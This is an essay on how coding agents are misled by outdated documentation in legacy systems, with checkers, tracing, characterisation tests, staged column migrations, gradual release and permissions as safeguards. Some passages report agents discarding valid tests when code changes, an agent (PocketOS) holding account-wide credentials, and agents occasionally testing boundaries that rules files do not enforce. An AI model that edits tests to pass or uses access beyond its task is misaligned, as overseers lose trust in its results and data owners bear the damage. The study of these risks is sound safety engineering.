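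Nobody has tested entries in this form on a legacy system, but one project shows why it helps to make gaps in documentation visible. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a 108,000-line multiplayer game, with 34 specifications written for agents, that one developer built with Claude Code. Before a change to the game's equipment, a search for the specification of the related "drop system" found nothing. The agent therefore wrote one from about ten source files before editing the game, and this revealed old code that the change had to deal with.

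Such entries take up more of the context window, so they suit facts where a mistake would have serious consequences. They also can't list a gap that nobody has thought of, but the writer always knows what the search covered and can at least record that.

### Checkers for outdated references

DOCER, the checker that Treude and Baltes ran on instruction files, reports a name as stale if the source code contained it when the file first appeared but no longer does. The search skips READMEs and instruction files, so a name doesn't count as present just because another document mentions it.

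This comparison filters out ordinary words that look like code, but it also misses some real errors. DOCER ignored 11,406 of 29,454 candidate names because they did not occur in the code when the file first appeared. Those would include any path that was wrong from the start. Ghimire and Damian estimated that such paths make up more than half of the real errors, and they suggest that checking a file when someone writes it may catch more problems than watching for later drift.

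When someone edits a document, a script can test whether each path in it exists, as Meta did for its guides. When someone changes code, a script can also search the documents for anything the change removes. This check should run before the team accepts the change, because late corrections are rare. In Ghimire and Damian's data, only 8% of the corrections to stale paths came more than 30 days after the code change.

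These checks need no language model and cost little to run. Their main drawback is false alarms, since about a third of the warnings Treude and Baltes inspected were wrong or unclear.

Name checkers miss changes in behaviour. *DocSync* (2026) gives the example of a function that used to return a value from memory and now makes a slow database query. Its name and inputs are the same, so a name checker finds nothing. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) observed no case of an agent checking documentation against code, so agents may not catch these changes unprompted. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a documentation system in daily use, concludes that a team can deal with such drift only by tracking code development and flagging outdated documents.

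### A warning when only the code has changed

In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) examined 29,669 code changes proposed by five agents from December 2024 to August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed no documentation file. Many of those changes may not have needed a documentation update, and the study gives no comparable figure for changes written by people.

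Code files changed without documentation were slightly more likely to need a bug fix within 90 days (16.6%) than files changed with it (14.9%). This doesn't show that the missing documentation caused the bugs. Counting fixes per proposed change instead of per file reversed the result, because the documented changes were 3.9 times larger and later fixes were therefore more likely to touch one of their files.

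In Vasilopoulos's game project, the combat specification still named old fields for characters' statistics after the developer had moved the statistics to a system that computes them. An agent that followed the outdated specification routed the damage calculations through the abandoned fields. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. The project had at least one other failure of this kind.

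A script now runs at the start of each session and compares recent commits with a table that assigns source files to subsystems. If a subsystem's files have changed but its specification has not, the script adds a warning to the agent's context. In the case of the combat error, the agent would have seen a warning to distrust the specification before it planned anything.

The script detects only that a file changed, so it also warns about changes that leave the specification true, and it misses jobs that someone adds directly to a server. Vasilopoulos does not report how often its warnings were right. One developer on a new system spent about one to two hours a week keeping all the project's documents current. An old system with many teams would need more time, and someone would first have to write the table.

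### Written rules as executable checks

A warning prevents a wrong change only if the agent acts on it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into small programs that can block an action.

The tool first attaches each rule to the headings above it, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and sorts it by type. For rules about commands, the tool sets up a substitute program that runs in place of the real one. If a rule forbids "npm run compile" and the agent enters that command, the substitute blocks it and displays the rule. The tool checks rules about code by searching the program's syntax tree, and rules about structure by mapping which parts of the program import which. Some design principles are too vague for these checks, so a model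 judges them and can only issue a warning.

Sharma tested the tool on 300 repair tasks from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2. With the tool, the agent's final change broke no rule in 88.3% of tasks, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file. This comparison favours the tool, because the same checks guided the agent and graded the result. The agent also solved more tasks as measured by the projects' own tests, which are more independent evidence (57.3% against 53.0%). Tasks took 29% longer on average. People who inspected a sample of the violations that the checks had found in existing code confirmed 83% of them.

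*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) found a similar effect with corrections that users had once given to coding agents. Across six models, agents complied in 54.0% of cases when they received the relevant rules as text and in 70.1% when a program also checked their work. In the full system, a check can return "unknown" if it lacks evidence, and this does not count as compliance. A search for uses of a database column should work the same way.

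Neither tool establishes that a rule is true, and a check enforces an outdated rule as firmly as a current one. Sharma argues that a block at least forces someone to decide whether the action or the rule is wrong, but an agent working overnight may obey the rule without anyone making that decision. The project that forbids a JSON library but imports it in 107 places would immediately fail a check of the whole repository. It could apply the check only to changed code, which ContextCov allows, and follow Ghimire and Damian's advice to state the target, the present exceptions and the direction of the change.

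For legacy systems, the most useful rule may be a procedural one, such as rejecting any database change that drops a column without an approved list of the column's readers. A program can enforce this rule even though it can't verify that nobody reads a column such as old_rate.

### A list of readers and writers

Before an agent changes stored data, its plan should name every program that reads or writes the data and give evidence for each. For the "referrer" column in the invented kitchenware shop, the list might look like this on 3 June:

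| Program | Use of the column | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shop program | Writes it with every order | Repository search, 3 June |
| Commission job | Reads it on the last day of the month | Database query log, 31 May |
| Finance team's spreadsheets | Unknown | Not examined |
| Annual reports | Unknown | Query log covers only May |

The two unknown entries should block the deletion until someone resolves them. Resolving them takes time, often from people outside the programming team, so blocking makes sense for changes to shared or stored data but not for every edit.

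Mohammadi and colleagues propose a similar record for all edits. Before each edit, the agent would log the facts it relies on and the version of the file each fact came from. They point out that the log records only what the agent claims to have relied on, so someone still has to verify it.

Predicting the list from the code alone works poorly even within one repository. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) labelled 1,931 code changes in 22 Java projects to see which were consequences of another change. Their best method gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the original change, the bug report and a list of linked code. It scored 33.3% on F1, a measure that combines the share of affected parts found with the share of named parts that were affected. An earlier tool scored 25.0%. It found 36.3% of the affected parts, and only 28.2% of the parts it named were correct.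 Current models would probably do better than these models from 2024 and 2025, but every part they had to find was in files they could have searched, and the commission job is not in such files.

### What a trace of the running system can show

Run-time tracing looks for links between programs while they run. Ripple, a tool by Landau and colleagues, does this without access to source code, so it is suitable for old software.

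An engineer installs Ripple on each machine and names one program to start from. When that program sends data over the network, Ripple adds a 16-byte label to the header of one packet. Ripple on the receiving machine detects the label and records which program reads from the connection. It then follows that program's connections too, gradually building a map of how the programs connect. Network addresses alone would be less reliable, because routers and containers often rewrite them. If the receiving machine doesn't have Ripple, the connection continues as normal.

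The researchers tested Ripple on three applications in three network configurations. Every link it reported was real. It found all the links in two of the applications, but only about 24 of 34 (71%) in the third. It missed three of the links because no chain of connections led to them from the starting program. Two rival tools found those three but, like Ripple, missed about seven others. The researchers explain that a link can't be observed if its two services exchange no data during the experiment. Ripple added only 0.7 to 3.1 milliseconds per request.

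A month-end job is silent in this sense for most of the month. A trace of one week, started on a random day, includes the last day of the month with a probability of about

$$\frac{7}{30} \approx 0.23$$

so it misses the job about three times out of four. For an annual report the chance of catching it is about 2%. A trace should therefore record the period it covers, and its user should read "no link found" as "no link found that week".

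Even after a full month of tracing, Ripple shows only that a program exchanges data with a database or a queue, not which column it reads or whose messages it processes. The database's query log can identify the column. Ripple also runs only on Linux and covers only TCP connections, so a mainframe with another operating system would need a different tool.

### Tests that record present behaviour

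A characterisation test records what a program does now, whether or not that is right, and compares it with the program's behaviour after a change. For the payroll system, the team copies the data for May, sets the date that the programs see to a fixed value, runs the month-end job and saves every payslip. After the agent's change, the team runs the job again on the same data. If the agent has dropped old_rate, the job stops or the amounts differ, and the team finds out on 3 June instead of the 28th.

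The expected results come from the running system, so they can't contain errors copied from the documentation. But the team has to know that the job exists in order to run it. The team also needs realistic data, which is confidential in a payroll system.

The method also preserves old faults. If the program uses last year's tax allowance, the recorded payslips are wrong, and a correct change will fail the comparison. *AgentModernize* (2026), a system for rewriting legacy software, takes its expected results from a specification instead, to avoid testing a translation against itself, but any error in the specification then passes into the tests. Where the recorded results and the specification disagree, someone who knows the business has to decide which is right.

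Recorded results cover only the cases in the data. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing tests are evidence only of the behaviour they exercise. It cites researchers who ran the old and new programs on many additional inputs and found differences that existing tests had missed.

The agent should be able to run these tests but not edit them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) examined what models do to tests when code changes. The models discarded an average of 8.8 valid tests and wrote 9.7 new ones. When the change left the code's behaviour the same, they discarded more, 10.9 on average, and the new set covered less of the code.

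Replaying traffic applies the same idea to whole services. The team records real requests and messages, sends them to the old and new versions in an isolated copy of the system, and compares the responses. If the copy includes the production cache and queue, the replay can expose cached prices that are still in pence and queued messages that still use the old field name. The copy must not send real parcels or emails. A recording made on an ordinary afternoon also won't cover the month-end run.

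### Changing a column in stages

The expand-then-contract method keeps old and new programs compatible throughout a change to a data format. Suppose the kitchenware shop wants to replace `referrer`, which holds a website's name, with `partner_id`, which holds the website's number, and the team does not yet know about the commission job.

1. On 3 June the team adds partner_id and leaves referrer as it is.
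2. The shop program starts to fill both columns, and a separate program fills partner_id for older orders. The team compares the columns and corrects any differences.
3. Every known reader switches to partner_id, while the database logs each query that still reads referrer. On 30 June the log shows the commission job. The job has paid the right amounts, because referrer is still there, and the team now converts it.
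4. When no more queries appear, the team withdraws permission to read referrer but keeps filling it. Any remaining reader stops with an error, and the team can restore the permission within minutes. Emptying the column would be worse, since a reader might then fail silently.
5. The team saves a copy of the column, stops filling it and deletes it.

The wait before the last step has to be long enough for the rarest reader to run. It also has to outlast any data in the old format, and the period in which the team might return to the previous version:

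$$W \geq \max(T_{\text{run}}, T_{\text{data}}, T_{\text{return}})$$

If nothing read the column less often than the commission job, a 31-day wait would be enough, because any 31 consecutive days include the end of a month. An annual report raises the wait to 366 days, even if cached copies expire after one day and the team never rolls back more than two weeks. The team can't calculate the wait for a reader it doesn't know about, so the business calendar is a better guide than the log. For a column that affects payments, 13 months would cover every annual process and allow for late runs.

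When a message field is renamed, the receiving program usually has to accept the old name for as long as messages using it remain. Before the shop program switches from "qty" to "quantity", the warehouse program must accept both names. The 40,000 messages left from the sale are gone in under 14 minutes, but failed messages may stay in the dead-letter queue for weeks, and someone may still resend them.

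This method requires extra code and leaves two versions of the same fact in place for a long time. Teams also forget to finish the migration. Zhu and colleagues found that agents have difficulty working with half-finished migrations, so the instruction file should state which column is the new one and when the old one can be removed.

GitLab follows the same principle when it removes a column over three releases. Zhang, Yang and colleagues analysed upgrade failures that show why engineers want to follow it.

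### Gradual release, permissions and restoration

In a gradual release, a team gives the new version a small share of the work and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. How much this reveals depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose that a change spoils one order in 1,000 and the shop receives 60,000 orders a day. With 1% of the orders, the new version handles 600 a day, and the chance of at least one spoiled order on the first day is

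$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 0.45$$

With 10% it is over 99%. Someone or something also has to notice the spoiled order.

Removing the shop's price cache would be easier to catch. The database can handle 2,000 requests a second and normally receives 500. If 5% of the servers run without the cache at busy times, the load rises to 975, an increase that is easy to see but still safe. At 20%, the load would reach 2,400 and overload the database. The team has to watch the database, though, because the new version itself seems to work well.

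Gradual release does little for a job that runs once a month. During the release, the old and new versions use the same data, so this approach is safe only if each version can read what the other writes, as in the staged column change.

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do when it acts on a wrong belief. An agent that works on a test system should have no credentials for production, and deleting stored data should require a credential that a person holds. The PocketOS agent had a token that worked across the whole account. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested whether a rules file could restrict four coding agents in the same way and concluded that it works only as advice, because nothing enforces it. Access limits belong in the agent's setup instead. The paper's evidence is thin because there were only 15 runs per boundary, the agents rarely tried to cross one, and a script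 mistake placed an enforcing gate in front of runs that should have had none.

Narrow permissions slow work down because people have to approve more steps. They also can't stop a change that a person approves based on the same false summary.

Restoring from a backup is the last resort. The team should practise it on a separate machine beforehand, because a backup job can complete without producing a usable backup. The backup in Wu's system failed for 60 days while the checks showed normal operation, and a test restore would have exposed the failure.

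Backups must also be kept for longer than an error can go unnoticed. The shop kept its backups for only 14 days, which was too short. Restoring a backup also can't reverse a salary payment or bring back a parcel, so the team needs a list of the people affected as well as the lost data.

### Should agents ignore documentation and read the code?

There is some case for simply removing documents that mislead agents when the code contains the facts they cover. The code can't be out of date about itself, and the outdated standard that Mohammadi and colleagues tested did more harm than having no standard.

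Reading the code was not enough in that experiment either, since agents with no written standard still chose the worse form in most decisions. Agents can also form a false belief without any document. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' tests, they guessed the old folder after the outdated line was removed. The one-sentence instruction to prefer the code in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* helps only where the code and the document visibly disagree.

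Some facts are hard to work out from code even when the code contains them. Vasilopoulos's game saves permanent data in one place and temporary data in another, and mixing them up can erase a player's gold. Agents used the specification of this save system in 74 sessions, and the project recorded no bugs in saving. This only suggests that the specification helped, because there was no comparison without it.

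For legacy systems, the objection doesn't hold for facts outside the repository, such as the commission job's use of referrer. It makes sense for agents to rely on the code where they can, and for documentation to cover only what the code can't show: outside readers of the data, schedules, limits, and the reasons for odd-looking settings.

### Will stronger models remove the problem?

Stronger models should make several of these errors rarer, because they misread less code and may be better at noticing when something is missing. In tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, Claude Opus reported being blocked far more often than the smaller Claude Haiku did. A capable model might also notice that the shop fills a column it never reads, and ask who does read it.

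But an agent can recognise a gap without being able to fill it. In the same study, Haiku processed 5.7 million tokens to finish the task when it had all the facts, and Opus processed 0.46 million. When facts were missing, neither model completed the work that depended on them.

Access would help a stronger model most. If it can read the scheduler's settings and the database's query log, it can look for the commission job itself, probably faster and more thoroughly than a person would. The company then has to decide how much of its production system an agent may see. Read access is enough for this search and avoids the risk that PocketOS took. If a dependency is recorded only in a colleague's memory, the model still needs that colleague to be available to answer its questions.
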